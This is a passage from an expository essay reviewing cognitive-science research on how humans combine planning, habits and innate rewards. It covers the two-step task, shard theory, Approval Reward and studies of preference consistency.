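The volunteers' choices fell between the two patterns. They repeated a first choice more often after a win, as a habit learner would, but this tendency was weaker when the win had followed a rare transition. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that combines the planner's and the habit learner's values in fixed proportions, and the planner's typical share was about 0.39. In the example, the combined value of left is 0.023 higher than that of right after a win through a rare transition, and 0.038 higher after a win through a common one. In brain scans, a signal in the ventral striatum that researchers had linked to learning from reward alone also reflected the planner's predictions, in about the same proportions as the choices did.

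For almost ten years, most researchers took this to mean that two systems work side by side in everyone. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) suspected that many players had misunderstood the game, so they kept its structure but explained it with a story. The player chooses one of two magic carpets to ride. Each carpet normally flies to its own mountain, but the wind sometimes blows it to the other one. On the mountain, the player plays music for genies, who may pay with a gold coin. The story gives a reason for every feature of the game, including the rare transitions. People who got these instructions chose almost entirely as planners, with little or no sign of the habit learner.

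Feher da Silva and Hare also showed with simulations that a pure planner with a mistaken world model can look like a mixture of planning and habit. One of their simulated planners learned less from rare transitions than from common ones, as a player might who thinks rare transitions are flukes. For example, if its learning rate is 0.1 after a common transition and 0.02 after a rare one, it prefers to repeat its choice by 0.02 after a common win but prefers to switch by only 0.004 after a rare win. Averaged over the two cases, winning makes it more likely to repeat its choice, and losing makes it less likely to. An analyst would attribute this pattern to habit, even though the planner has none.

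The 2011 result therefore can't show by itself that habits influenced the players. It is still good evidence of planning, because a habit learner in this model would respond to rare and common wins in the same way. The 2020 study doesn't rule out habits outside the game. It had few players, who were well informed and under little time pressure, and old responses show up most clearly when people have to hurry. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* tested another possibility, that people plan but choose whole sequences, such as "left, then the top symbol", and repeat a sequence that has just won. In two experiments, people did this but also learned from reward without planning, so some of the apparent habit may be real.

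Another problem with the original game is that planning barely increases a player's winnings. Suppose the best symbol on the blue screen wins 65% of the time and the best on the pink screen 50%. Going right then wins 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 50 = 60.5% of the time, and going left wins 54.5%. The difference is only six percentage points even for a player who knows the odds exactly, which no player does because the odds drift. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* confirmed that planners earn no more than habit learners in this version. Researchers have since built versions that reward planning more, and *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* used data from both kinds. Researchers also now tell players how the game works more often. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026), players flew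 spaceships to planets and knew that each ship could end up at either planet.

### How people shorten the search

The two-step task needs little search, since a player has only two first choices to compare. In harder problems, people have to ignore most of the possibilities. Quentin Huys and colleagues (2012) studied one way they do this. Volunteers learned to move among six positions, with two possible moves from each. Every move won or lost a known number of points, and players had to plan between two and eight moves to finish with the most points they could, which meant up to 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences.

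Players tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as it ran into a large loss. Huys and his colleagues called this pruning, because the player cuts a branch from the tree of possible futures. Pruning saves a lot of work, since a player who rejects one of the two first moves has only 128 sequences left to consider. But it can also make the player miss a good route. If a move that loses 70 points leads to one that wins 140, the two moves together gain 70 points, and a player who stops at the loss won't discover this. People in one group faced losses of 70 points and pruned anyway, although the best route often went through the loss.

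An efficient planner would prune only when the effort saved mattered more than the points it might lose. These players instead seemed to recoil from losses, and this tendency was stronger in those who reported more symptoms of low mood. Huys and his colleagues concluded that an automatic reaction to losses was shaping the players' planning. The players still predicted and compared outcomes, but that reaction determined which outcomes they considered.

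People also simplify the problem before they search it. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022) had volunteers find their way through mazes on a screen and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. A wall at the far side of a maze makes no difference to someone who is never going to walk there. Ho and his colleagues proposed that people plan with the simplified version c that maximises

value(c) = U(plan made using c) − cost(c)

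where U is how well the plan works in the real maze, and the cost rises with the number of obstacles the person has to keep in mind. A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 simplified versions. If ignoring an obstacle would send you straight into it, the loss in U is large and you should keep it. If your route never comes near it, you should drop it. People reported being more aware of the obstacles that the theory told them to keep, and tests of memory agreed with their reports.

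The equation has the same form as Lieder and Griffiths's rule for choosing a heuristic, and it also leaves open how people arrive at their choices. Ho's experiments show that people's simplified mazes come close to the equation's solutions, but they don't show how people construct those mazes. A person might, for instance, first look along the direct line to the goal and add an obstacle to the simplified maze only when they come to it.

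Skill changes how far people look. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players take turns to place pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers modelled each player as a search that works as follows:

1. Score the positions that each possible move would lead to, using features such as three pieces in a row with a gap beside them.
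2. Drop the moves whose positions score much lower than the best.
3. Take the most promising line and look one move further along it.
4. Repeat until the search stops, then play the move that now looks best.

The model also sometimes misses a feature, as people do. Fitting it to each person's moves gave an estimate of how many moves ahead that person was looking. This planning depth rose as volunteers practised over five laboratory sessions. In a much larger group of people who played on their phones, it was higher in stronger players.

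Planning depth is estimated from a model, so a player who had learned better features might look like one who searched deeper. To address this, van Opheusden and his colleagues checked that the model also predicted how long people took over a move and where they looked on the board. In a 2025 study, *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes played four-in-a-row worse than other people because, according to the model, they searched less deeply and overlooked more. The same study found little sign of planning in any group, patients or not, on a version of the two-step task, which shows how much a measurement of human planning depends on the game.

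### Why planning may have evolved

An animal that learns only from the results of its actions risks being eaten when it makes a mistake. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called animals that can test actions in their heads Popperian creatures, after Karl Popper's remark that our hypotheses can die in our place. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* uses this idea to explain why mental trial and error would be useful, but also warns that many famous feats of animal problem-solving have simpler explanations.

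Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver (2020) proposed that planning isn't found in all animals because its usefulness depends on how far an animal can see. Light fades quickly in water, so a fish often notices a predator only when it is close, and by then a fast reflex is more useful than a plan. When vertebrates came onto land, they could see much further, and an animal that saw a predator far away had time to think about what to do. MacIver and others had estimated in 2017 that the move to land, together with larger eyes, made the volume of space an animal could watch about a million times as large.

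Mugan and MacIver tested this with simulations in which a prey animal had to cross a grid to reach safety while a predator hunted it. In some runs the prey followed paths that had worked before. In others it imagined up to thousands of possible futures and chose the move with the best imagined outcome. The researchers varied how far the animals could see and how much cover there was.

Planning helped little in conditions like those in water. On land, its value depended on the landscape. In the open, the predator could see the prey wherever it went, so the prey had few useful plans to choose from. In dense cover, neither could see far enough to plan. Planning helped most where patches of cover alternated with open ground, as in a savanna, because the prey could use what it saw to choose a route that kept it out of sight.

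A simulation like this can show that planning gives an advantage under certain assumptions and that it wouldn't help equally everywhere, but not that our ancestors learned to plan for this reason. Mugan and MacIver gave their prey the ability to plan and tested whether it helped, so their simulation doesn't show how natural selection could have built that ability in small steps, or whether the benefit would have outweighed the drawbacks of extra brain tissue. Finding scattered food or dealing with rivals might also have favoured planning. Biologists can test the theory by comparing related species. If it is right, those that live in patchy landscapes and see far should plan better than those that live in open water or thick forest.

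### Planning and the four steps

Judging from their moves, timing and eye movements, people playing four-in-a-row appear to go through all four steps of consequentialism in the cognitive sense (prediction, ranking, search and choice). Well-instructed players of the two-step task at least predict and compare outcomes. Both groups use a world model to search before they act, so some human behaviour is consequentialist in the strict sense and doesn't just look that way.

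Older mechanisms influence each step, however. The predictions come from a world model that leaves out whatever seemed irrelevant, so a player who thinks rare transitions are flukes will plan competently but with a wrong model of the game. The ranking of outcomes depends on wants that the planner didn't choose. Even if a jay worked out the best place to hide its nuts, its urge to hide them would still come from natural selection. During the search, a reflexive aversion to losses can make the planner abandon a branch before seeing where it leads.

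People rely on stored rules most at the point where their search stops. Someone who looks four moves ahead in a game of twenty has to judge the resulting position without searching further. The model of four-in-a-row does this by counting features, and players presumably learn from past games which features are good signs. A habit learner uses a stored value to choose an action directly, whereas a planner can use one to score a position it has only imagined. A shallow search is enough if the stored judgement is accurate. Otherwise, looking a few more moves ahead may correct it.

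How much a person gains by searching further depends on the problem. Stronger players of four-in-a-row look further ahead, as one would expect if people do better the more closely they approximate a full search. In the original two-step task, however, planners and habit learners earn about the same.

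## How instincts, habits and plans combine in one person

Suppose you drive home from work the same way every day, and one morning you promise to buy toilet paper on the way back. At the turning for the shop, your habit is to drive straight on, but your plan is to turn off. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) uses a case like this to introduce the problem of how a brain with more than one way to choose an action settles which one to use. How it does this affects how closely a person resembles a purely goal-directed agent. Someone whose planning uses habits as tools is much closer to such an agent than someone whose planning pursues whatever goal a habit has picked.

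### Following the less uncertain system

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) modeled a planner and a habit learner working side by side. Both estimate how likely an action is to eventually lead to a reward. The planner searches through the situations that could follow, while the habit learner looks up a stored number. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain tracks how reliable each system's predictions are and follows the less uncertain one, a process called arbitration.

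The planner and the habit learner make different kinds of error. The planner learns a lot from each experience, because a discovery about one step immediately changes its estimate for every action that leads there. But it can't explore every branch, so each further step of search adds some error. The habit learner avoids that error because it only looks up a value, but it learns slowly. It updates the value of an early action from the stored value of the next one, so a reward changes the values of earlier actions one step at a time.

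In an example with invented numbers, a rat presses a lever and then goes to a tray for food, so the tray is one step from the food and the lever is two. If n is the number of experiences recent enough to count, the planner's uncertainty is 1/n plus 0.02 for each step it looks ahead, and the habit learner's is 3/n. Old experience goes out of date as conditions change, so n never rises above 80. If the rat has two actions that earn different foods, it divides its experience between them, and n never rises above 40 for either.

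| Action and training | n | Planner's uncertainty | Habit learner's uncertainty | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, short training | 10 | 0.140 | 0.300 | Planner |
| Lever, long training | 80 | 0.053 | 0.038 | Habit learner |
| Tray, long training | 80 | 0.033 | 0.038 | Planner |
| Lever, long training, two actions and two foods | 40 | 0.065 | 0.075 | Planner |

The simulations by Daw, Niv and Dayan calculated the uncertainties from the rat's simulated experience and produced the same pattern, which matches what real rats do when experimenters make a food unattractive. After long training, the rats keep pressing the lever for that food, but not if they learned two actions for two foods. They also visit the tray less often, but the evidence for this is weaker because the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of animals.

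Studies of brain damage in rats suggest that there are two systems. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum still respond when a food loses its value, however long they have trained. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, makes even briefly trained rats ignore the loss. Each system can apparently take over when the other is missing.

Most of these results were already known when the three researchers built their model, so matching them is less impressive than predicting them would have been. The researchers did also make some predictions. One concerns the finding that rats sometimes have to taste a food in its unattractive state before they stop working for it. If tasting helps by making the planner's estimates more certain, so that the planner controls behavior instead of the habit system, then rats with a damaged habit system shouldn't need the taste.

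Some economists have described impulses as interfering with a rational planner. Another model treats habit and planning as two systems that pursue the same rewards, with habit as an approximation that takes little computation and is sometimes more accurate. Choosing between them therefore affects how a person pursues a goal that is already set.

### The cost of planning

Planning also needs mental resources that other tasks may be using. In one experiment, people playing the two-step task sometimes had to remember two numbers as they played, and on those trials they showed almost no sign of planning. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) disrupted a region on the right side of the prefrontal cortex and found that people relied more on stored values. Disrupting the same region on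 the left impaired planning only in people with a low working memory capacity. These results show that planning depends on certain brain functions, but they don't show how the brain decides when to plan, because impairing the ability to plan would reduce planning under any decision rule.

Kool and colleagues proposed that the brain plans when the extra reward is worth the effort, much as in Lieder and Griffiths's rule for choosing a heuristic. If so, people should plan more when the stakes are higher, but only in tasks where planning earns more reward. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found this pattern in 2017. Uncertainty alone doesn't easily explain it, since a larger prize doesn't make either system's predictions more reliable.

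According to *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, people planned more as a task became more complex, but fell back on stored values when it was both complex and highly uncertain. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) had reviewed proposals for how the brain chooses between planning and habit, and concluded that much more work was necessary.

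The idea that habits and goal-directed control compete may be too simple. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* describes an experiment in which people practised a sequence of actions that sometimes suited their current goal and sometimes worked against it. Although they had only 600 milliseconds to respond, computer models of their choices suggested that at least half of the participants adjusted the habit's influence according to whether it suited the goal.

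### Planning a few steps and then using a stored value

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that a person can use both systems within a single decision. You imagine the first few steps, add up the rewards you expect from them, and then use a stored value for everything that comes after. They called this plan-until-habit. If you look two steps ahead, the value of an action is

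value = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × Q

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards you foresee, Q is the stored value of the best action in the situation you have reached, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With rewards of 1 and 2, a stored value of 10 and γ = 0.9, the action is worth 1 + 1.8 + 8.1 = 10.9. Someone who looks no steps ahead is acting purely from habit, and someone who looks all the way to the end is purely planning.

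The two-step task is too short to test this, so Keramati and his colleagues added a step. Players made a first choice, which led to one of two middle screens, and then a second, which led to one of four final screens. Both choices had a common result and a rare one, with the same odds as in the two-step task. Only one final screen held a reward at a time, and the reward stayed there for about five rounds before moving. They arranged the routes so that a final screen players reached rarely from one middle screen was one they reached often from the other. As a result, the three strategies lead to different first choices after a win.

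| Transitions before the win | Full planner | Plans one step, then uses habit | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

The second row shows how the first two strategies differ. A full planner knows that the winning screen is easier to reach through the other middle screen, so it switches. A player who plans only one step has stored a higher value for the middle screen they went through, and tries to get back there.

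Thirty students played, half with 2 seconds for each choice and half with 700 milliseconds. In both groups, the model that best explained their first choices combined full planning with plan-until-habit and included no pure habit. The 700-millisecond group relied more on plan-until-habit. At the second choice, where only one step remained, the weight of habit was 0.59 in that group and 0.37 in the 2-second group.

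The two groups had only 15 players each and, contrary to prediction, did not differ in how much they showed the plan-until-habit pattern after rounds without a win. Feher da Silva and Hare's warning about the two-step task may also apply, since a full planner who misunderstood the last transition could look like one who stopped planning a step early. But a player who ignored everything beyond the first step would have had no reason to prefer either first choice, because neither leads immediately to a reward. The players did have preferences, so something must have stood in for the later steps.

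A person who plans must also decide how far ahead to look and which options to examine. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, treat both decisions as depending on how useful the extra information would be. A chess player who has found one good move and one doubtful one may gain more by examining the doubtful one, if it could still turn out better.

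### Habits that choose goals, and plans that choose habits

Plan-until-habit uses stored values at the end of the search, but habit may also act at the beginning. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) proposes that habit selects the goal and planning then works out how to achieve it. Choosing a goal by habit saves effort, and planning the means keeps the person flexible. Someone who is used to exercising after work may head for the gym without considering anything else, but will look up another gym if theirs has closed.

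Cushman and Morris report that people spontaneously selected goals by habit and planned how to reach them in a task with several decisions in sequence. Keramati and colleagues found that this could not explain their results from a three-step game. If a win makes players aim again for the screen they had aimed for, even when they landed on a different one, they will repeat their first choice after every win, as a habit learner does. The players in the game did not do this. People may select goals by habit only in some tasks.

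A person who worked like this would pass some tests for planning and fail others. If you blocked their usual route, they would find another, which a creature with only a stored response could not do. But if the goal lost its value while they were elsewhere, they would keep pursuing it, and plan skillfully to reach it. Someone with an addiction may plan this way to get a drug they no longer enjoy. An observer who tested only for detours would conclude that they were fully goal-directed.

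*Hierarchical Action Control* describes the reverse arrangement, in which a goal-directed process selects habits to reach its goal. You decide to make tea, then fill the kettle and switch it on in a practised series of movements. On this view, a habit is a chain of actions that runs as a unit once it has started. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) used this view to predict that, in a task with two successive choices, a person who makes the first choice as part of such a chain should make the second out of habit too. The earlier experiments on action sequences support this view only in part, because people also learned single actions from reward.

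The two arrangements can occur in the same person on the same day. Kool and colleagues give the example of someone who habitually checks the traffic report before leaving work. The habit starts a search for a good route, and the chosen route may include a familiar stretch of road that the person drives without thinking.

### Shard theory

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the goal by paying people to win. Outside the laboratory, people have many goals, and those goals must come from somewhere. Pope and Turner's shard theory is an attempt to explain how people acquire them. Their main example is a baby who comes to value juice:

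1. Reward. Genes build a simple circuit in the baby's brain that produces a reward signal when the baby tastes sugar. The circuit contains no concept of juice.
2. Credit assignment. The baby waves its arms about, happens to get hold of a juice pouch and drinks. The reward strengthens the brain activity that led up to it. Researchers call the process that determines what to strengthen credit assignment.
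3. An influence tied to a context. That activity took place while the pouch was in view, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for a pouch when it sees one. The new tendency does nothing when there is no pouch. It is a simple shard.
4. A link to the world model. The baby also learns to predict its surroundings. Once it can represent a pouch behind its back, the shard can respond to that too, and the baby turns round.
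5. Bidding. When the child is old enough to consider plans, the juice shard makes plans that lead to juice more likely to win and may make others less likely. Other shards do the same for other things.

"Bidding" is a metaphor for this last effect. Shards don't need awareness to bid, and a simple one may be only a reflex. A similar competition occurs in lampreys, which are eel-like fish. Separate regions of a lamprey's brain control behaviours such as fleeing and tracking prey, and each sends the striatum a stronger signal when its behaviour is more urgent. The striatum suppresses every behaviour except the one with the strongest signal. This evidence supports the idea of competing influences, but it doesn't show that people learn theirs the way Pope and Turner describe, or that the influences compete over imagined plans.

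Pope and Turner start their account with a taste because they think genes can't specify much more than rewards for simple sensations. A brain learns the concept of death from experience, and different people may store it in different cells, so genes have no fixed place to attach a fear of death. They can attach a reward to the taste of sugar because taste buds develop in the same part of every body.

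The theory explains why people's values seem to change with the situation. Someone might ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning in front of them, but not donate the price of the suit to save a child in another country. On Pope and Turner's account, the person learned to help when somebody in need was close by, so seeing the drowning child activates the shard strongly, while reading about a distant child activates it only weakly. A purely goal-directed agent that cared only about how many children survived would treat the two cases alike.

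### Objections from heritability and vagueness

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that people's values are heritable. The heritability of a trait is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. A common way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary:

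heritability = 2 × (similarity of identical twins − similarity of fraternal twins)

If political attitudes correlate at 0.6 in identical twins and 0.4 in fraternal twins, the estimated heritability is 0.4, twice the difference. Real studies find that genes account for some of the variation in political attitudes. Miller argued that we should not expect this if people build their values out of their own history of rewards.

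Defenders of shard theory reply that genes can affect a value without encoding it. Mathematical ability seems to be heritable, though genes probably don't encode any mathematics. They may affect how fast a brain region learns, how its cells are connected at birth, or how strong a reward is. Suppose sugar produces a reward of 2 in one baby and 1 in another. If both learn the value of juice by drinking it, their stored values will settle at 2 and 1. If the difference in reward is genetic, their liking for juice is heritable, even though both learned it.

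The reply shows that heritable values can be learned, but it also makes shard theory harder to test, because the theory is now compatible with almost any degree of heritability. To test it, researchers would need to trace particular genes to their effects. Genes that changed the strength of simple rewards would fit the theory well, while genes that gave people a specific attitude regardless of the rewards they had experienced would count against it.

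Other critics found the theory not new enough or too vague. One complained that nearly all its true claims had already appeared in work on prediction in the brain and on minds made of many agents, and that its new terms make that work harder to find. Another, who liked the theory, wanted a mathematical definition. Without one, it isn't clear how many neurons make up a shard, whether a neuron can move between shards, or what behaviour the theory rules out.

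### A planner that serves the shards

Thane Ruthenis accepted much of shard theory but argued that it can't explain how quickly people change. Someone who has always given money to local causes may read a philosophical argument and start sending it abroad. If shards grow stronger only through reward, a new one should be too weak to beat a habit from childhood. Ruthenis also imagined a person trapped in a police state who works out which values the authorities want to see and displays them. That person reasons out a new way of behaving and follows it, without having a shard for each pretence.

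He concluded that people also have a general planner, which looks for plans that satisfy the shards as a whole. He left open whether the brain implements it as a separate mechanism, a group of shards that specialise in planning, or something in between. The planner develops to help bring about the outcomes the shards favour, but it can eventually handle any problem the person can think about. On this view, humans are fundamentally consequentialists who choose actions for their effects on the future state of the world. Their preferences about that future are complicated because the shards are complicated.

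A small calculation shows the difference from shard theory. Suppose your liking for sweet things adds 5 to the score of a plan to eat cake, and your concern for your health subtracts 3. With the cake on the table, both are fully active, so the total is +2 and you eat it. When you write a shopping list with no cake in sight, the liking is only a fifth as strong. It adds 1, so the total is −2 and you leave cake off the list. Shards alone would produce this inconsistency. A planner that always gave the liking two-fifths of its full strength would get 2 − 3 = −1 in both situations and refuse the cake. If it expected the sight of cake to overrule it, it might also keep you out of the kitchen.

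People give in to cake, and they also make plans to avoid it. Ruthenis allowed for both, saying that other shards sometimes overrule the planner and that people sometimes act automatically without using it.

The planner also has to work out what the shards favour, and many of them aren't preferences. A person who feels terror on seeing a spider can treat the terror as an unwanted reflex and try to get rid of it, or decide that they dislike spiders and avoid places where spiders live. Someone brought up to tell the truth may come to value honesty for its own sake, or see it as a rule that usually makes people happy and break it when it doesn't. Ruthenis used such cases to explain why people with similar upbringings can end up with different moral views.

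This weakens his description of people as approximate utility maximisers. A utility function is supposed to determine which plan is best, but here the planner must first interpret the shards, and more than one interpretation may be reasonable. An observer who can choose the interpretation after seeing the behaviour can also make almost any behaviour seem to serve the shards well. Shah raised this problem about utility functions in general.

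The examples of rapid change are better evidence, because they show that people can act on reasoning that no past reward has strengthened. A defender of shard theory could answer that the argument about charity persuades people by appealing to old shards, such as a wish to help others or to be consistent. The police state example is harder to explain this way, because fear for one's life can supply the motive, but the behaviour is new and finding it takes planning.

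### Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, asks why people, who can plan, so seldom lie, manipulate and exploit others when it would help them get what they want. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) proposes that the human brain has an innate reward for the approval of others, which he calls Approval Reward. He rejects the explanation that people aren't clever or reflective enough, and he also finds shard theory unsatisfying.

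The reward is strongest when you and another person are paying attention to each other. You feel good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems upset. The reward then spreads to similar situations, including when she is absent and you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes suspects that it acts thousands of times a day in most people. He traces it to a circuit centred on a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, but calls these groups hypothetical.

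Byrnes considers Approval Reward unusual because it responds to thoughts. Your friends can't see your intentions, but the reward system can react to them directly because it is in the same brain. If a trainer secretly rewarded a robot whenever he noticed it following a rule, Byrnes would expect the robot to learn to want the trainer to notice. A person with Approval Reward, by contrast, feels proud of following the rule even when nobody is watching.

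He also uses it to explain why people can want sweets but wish they didn't. An ordinary goal-directed agent has good reason to keep wanting something, because wanting it helps the agent get it. People, however, mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends and the people they admire. If those people admire open-mindedness, a person can welcome a change in their own goals, which a purely goal-directed agent would normally try to prevent.

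### The future doctor and the car

Byrnes argues that even long-term plans, which seem to be the clearest cases of people choosing actions for their distant results, usually depend on an immediate reward. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years may sign up for a chemistry class today. The usual account of learning from reward can't explain this. Even if a reward lost only 0.1% of its value for each day of delay, one that was 15 years away would count for about 0.4% of its full value. The student has also never been a doctor, so there is no past reward to learn from. Byrnes thinks the immediate reward is almost always the approval, real or imagined, that comes with being a person who is going to be a doctor.

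Byrnes's other example is someone who saves for three months to buy a car. He claims that the saver is already enjoying it, because they feel proud of the plan and tell their friends how it is going, or imagine telling them, even though saving looks like putting up with something unpleasant now for a benefit later.

Byrnes points out that people become suspicious of an action when they can't see who would approve of it. For example, some people take a highly paid job in order to give the money away, and he says that those who first hear of this tend to assume the person really wants the money and status. The practice became more common once there was a community that admired it.

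Other explanations also fit the everyday examples of the student and the saver. The saver may enjoy imagining the drive, and the student may fear being poor or like chemistry. They may also need no pleasant feeling. Adams and Dickinson's rats apparently combined what they knew about a lever with how they now felt about its food. If a person can do the same with an imagined future, the value of that future may be enough to motivate the first step.

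To separate these explanations, researchers could ask some people to keep a savings plan secret and others to report on it to friends. If secrecy made no difference, that wouldn't be enough to refute Byrnes, because savers can imagine an audience. The researchers would also have to measure pride. If people who neither felt nor expected pride carried out long plans as reliably as everyone else, that would cast serious doubt on his explanation. Evidence that pride came only after the plan had succeeded would also count against it.

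People who care little about approval are another test of Byrnes's account. He says that sociopaths can be more like ruthless planners in certain ways. But if approval usually gets people started on long plans, people who care little about it should also have more trouble with such plans, unless another reward takes its place. The checklist clinicians use most often for psychopathy includes impulsiveness and a lack of realistic long-term goals. This fits his account of the student, although psychopaths differ from other people in many ways that could each be the cause. A callous person who plans patiently for years would fit his account of ruthlessness but would need some other source of motivation.

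It is also unclear whether Approval Reward is innate. Babies get food and comfort from adults who are pleased with them, so they could learn to value approval the way Pope and Turner's baby learns to value juice. Approval Reward would then be a very large shard. To show that it is innate, researchers would have to find the circuit that produces it, or show that babies find approval rewarding before they could have learned to connect it with anything else.

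### What sets the goal that planning serves

The accounts agree that people plan, and most of them agree that planning works for something older. They differ over what that is.

| Account | What sets the goal |
|---|---|
| Arbitration (Daw, Niv and Dayan) | Reward, which planning and habit both pursue |
| Plan-until-habit (Keramati and colleagues) | Reward, with stored values standing in for what lies beyond the search |
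| Habitual goals (Cushman and Morris) | A stored value attached to the goal itself |
| Shard theory (Pope and Turner) | Whichever learned influences the situation activates |
| A general planner (Ruthenis) | All the shards together, as the planner interprets them |
| Approval Reward (Byrnes) | Innate rewards, above all the approval of others |

Some of these answers can be true together. An innate reward for approval could create shards, and a general planner could serve those shards, using stored values where its search stops. The experiments provide much better evidence that people plan with stored values than for any account of where human goals come from, because players who want to win money have already accepted the experimenter's goal.

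The accounts conflict over what happens when a person learns something new about an old goal. Imagine a woman who has given to the same charity for years and reads, alone at home, that it wastes the money. If habit selects her goals, she will keep trying to support it, and may even find a cheaper way to send the donation. If shards determine her choice, what she does depends on whether the report reminds her of the people she hoped to help. If she plans as Ruthenis describes, she will work out what the donations were for and look for a charity that serves that purpose better. On Byrnes's account, she will switch if she can imagine the people she admires approving of the switch, and will find it harder if they all support her current charity.

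## Whether goal-directed search explains what people achieve

Yudkowsky's stronger claim was that what people do works only to the extent that it approximates consequentialism. If he is right, people should do better when their choices come closer to the ideal, and badly when they leave out the steps of a search. The claim would be weakened if people regularly achieved difficult things by methods that no person or earlier process had selected for their results. A narrower version would be weakened if people did just as well without planning.

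In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said that emotions and reward signals, which evolution built deeply into people, drive them to pursue goals. Yudkowsky recalled once arguing to the economist Robin Hanson that the human brain has a visual cortex but no car-design cortex, yet people design cars. An instinct can't explain that, since our ancestors had no cars. General planning could explain it, but so could the accumulated designs of many earlier engineers.

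### How consistent people's choices are

A single utility function can describe someone's choices only if those choices are consistent. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked students to choose between pairs of gambles from this list.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
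| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw each chance as a shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Most of them usually took the larger prize when they compared neighbours. But when they compared a with e, the difference in chances was obvious, and they tended to take e. So they preferred a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a, a circle like the one that cost the academic $60. They seem to have used a heuristic that ignores small differences in probability.

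Tversky selected these eight students from a group of 18 because they had already shown signs of the pattern, so his experiment doesn't show how common it is. He also had each student choose between the same two gambles 20 times. Their choices varied, and he counted the gamble a student chose more often as the one they preferred.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011) pointed out that a person's most frequent choices can form a cycle even if each of their rankings is consistent. Suppose you rank three gambles, from best to worst, as A, B, C a third of the time, as B, C, A another third, and as C, A, B the rest of the time. You will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

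A stricter test uses the fact that any consistent ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. If P(A, B) is how often you choose A over B, then

P(A, C) ≥ P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1

If someone's ranking of three options varies but is always consistent, and they choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, they must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Regenwetter and his colleagues applied tests of this kind to Tversky's data and reconsidered more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They concluded that data from many of the studies designed to produce circular choices were compatible with consistent rankings that vary.

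People may seldom have circular preferences, but that doesn't mean they have one stable utility function. A person whose ranking changes between two trials a minute apart isn't maximising the same function in both.

Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman (2014) measured consistency in over a thousand Dutch adults and compared it with their wealth. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times. The rate at which they could exchange money in one account for money in the other changed from round to round. The computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and paid out only the money in it.

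To see how the researchers scored the choices, suppose you buy bundle P for $100 when bundle Q would have cost $90. Later, at different prices, you buy Q for $100 when P would have cost $95. Each time you passed up the cheaper bundle, so if you always want more money, the two choices conflict. The conflict disappears if you wasted slightly more than 5% of your budget, because the rest would not have bought P the second time. Your score is therefore 0.95. Someone whose choices never conflict scores 1.

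The average score was about 0.88, so people were fairly consistent but far from perfect. Households in which the person tested scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more wealth. This is what we would expect if Yudkowsky's claim were true, but people who are careful with numbers might both score higher and save more, even if consistency itself doesn't increase wealth.

The score also measures only coherence. Someone who always put half the budget in each account would score a perfect 1 without comparing any options. So would someone who always put everything in the left-hand account, even when the right-hand one paid more for the same money and was just as likely to be picked.

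### Goals that people don't pursue very hard

These experiments give people a goal and a set of options, but in ordinary life people have to find the options themselves. Anna Salamon argued in *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010) that they rarely try very hard. She was replying to a forum member's example of a man who wants only to be the best comedian ever and prepares by watching re-runs of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Her own examples include people who train for years "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries, and people who type with two fingers for hours every day but never try a typing course.

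Salamon granted that people have goals in a limited sense. They tell others what they are aiming for, choose activities that fit the role, and feel pleased or disappointed with the result. But they don't automatically ask how they could tell whether they were succeeding, find out how others have managed it, or test unfamiliar methods and track which ones work. They often don't even check that they really want what they say they want. Most of the time they act from habit or do whatever feels associated with the goal.

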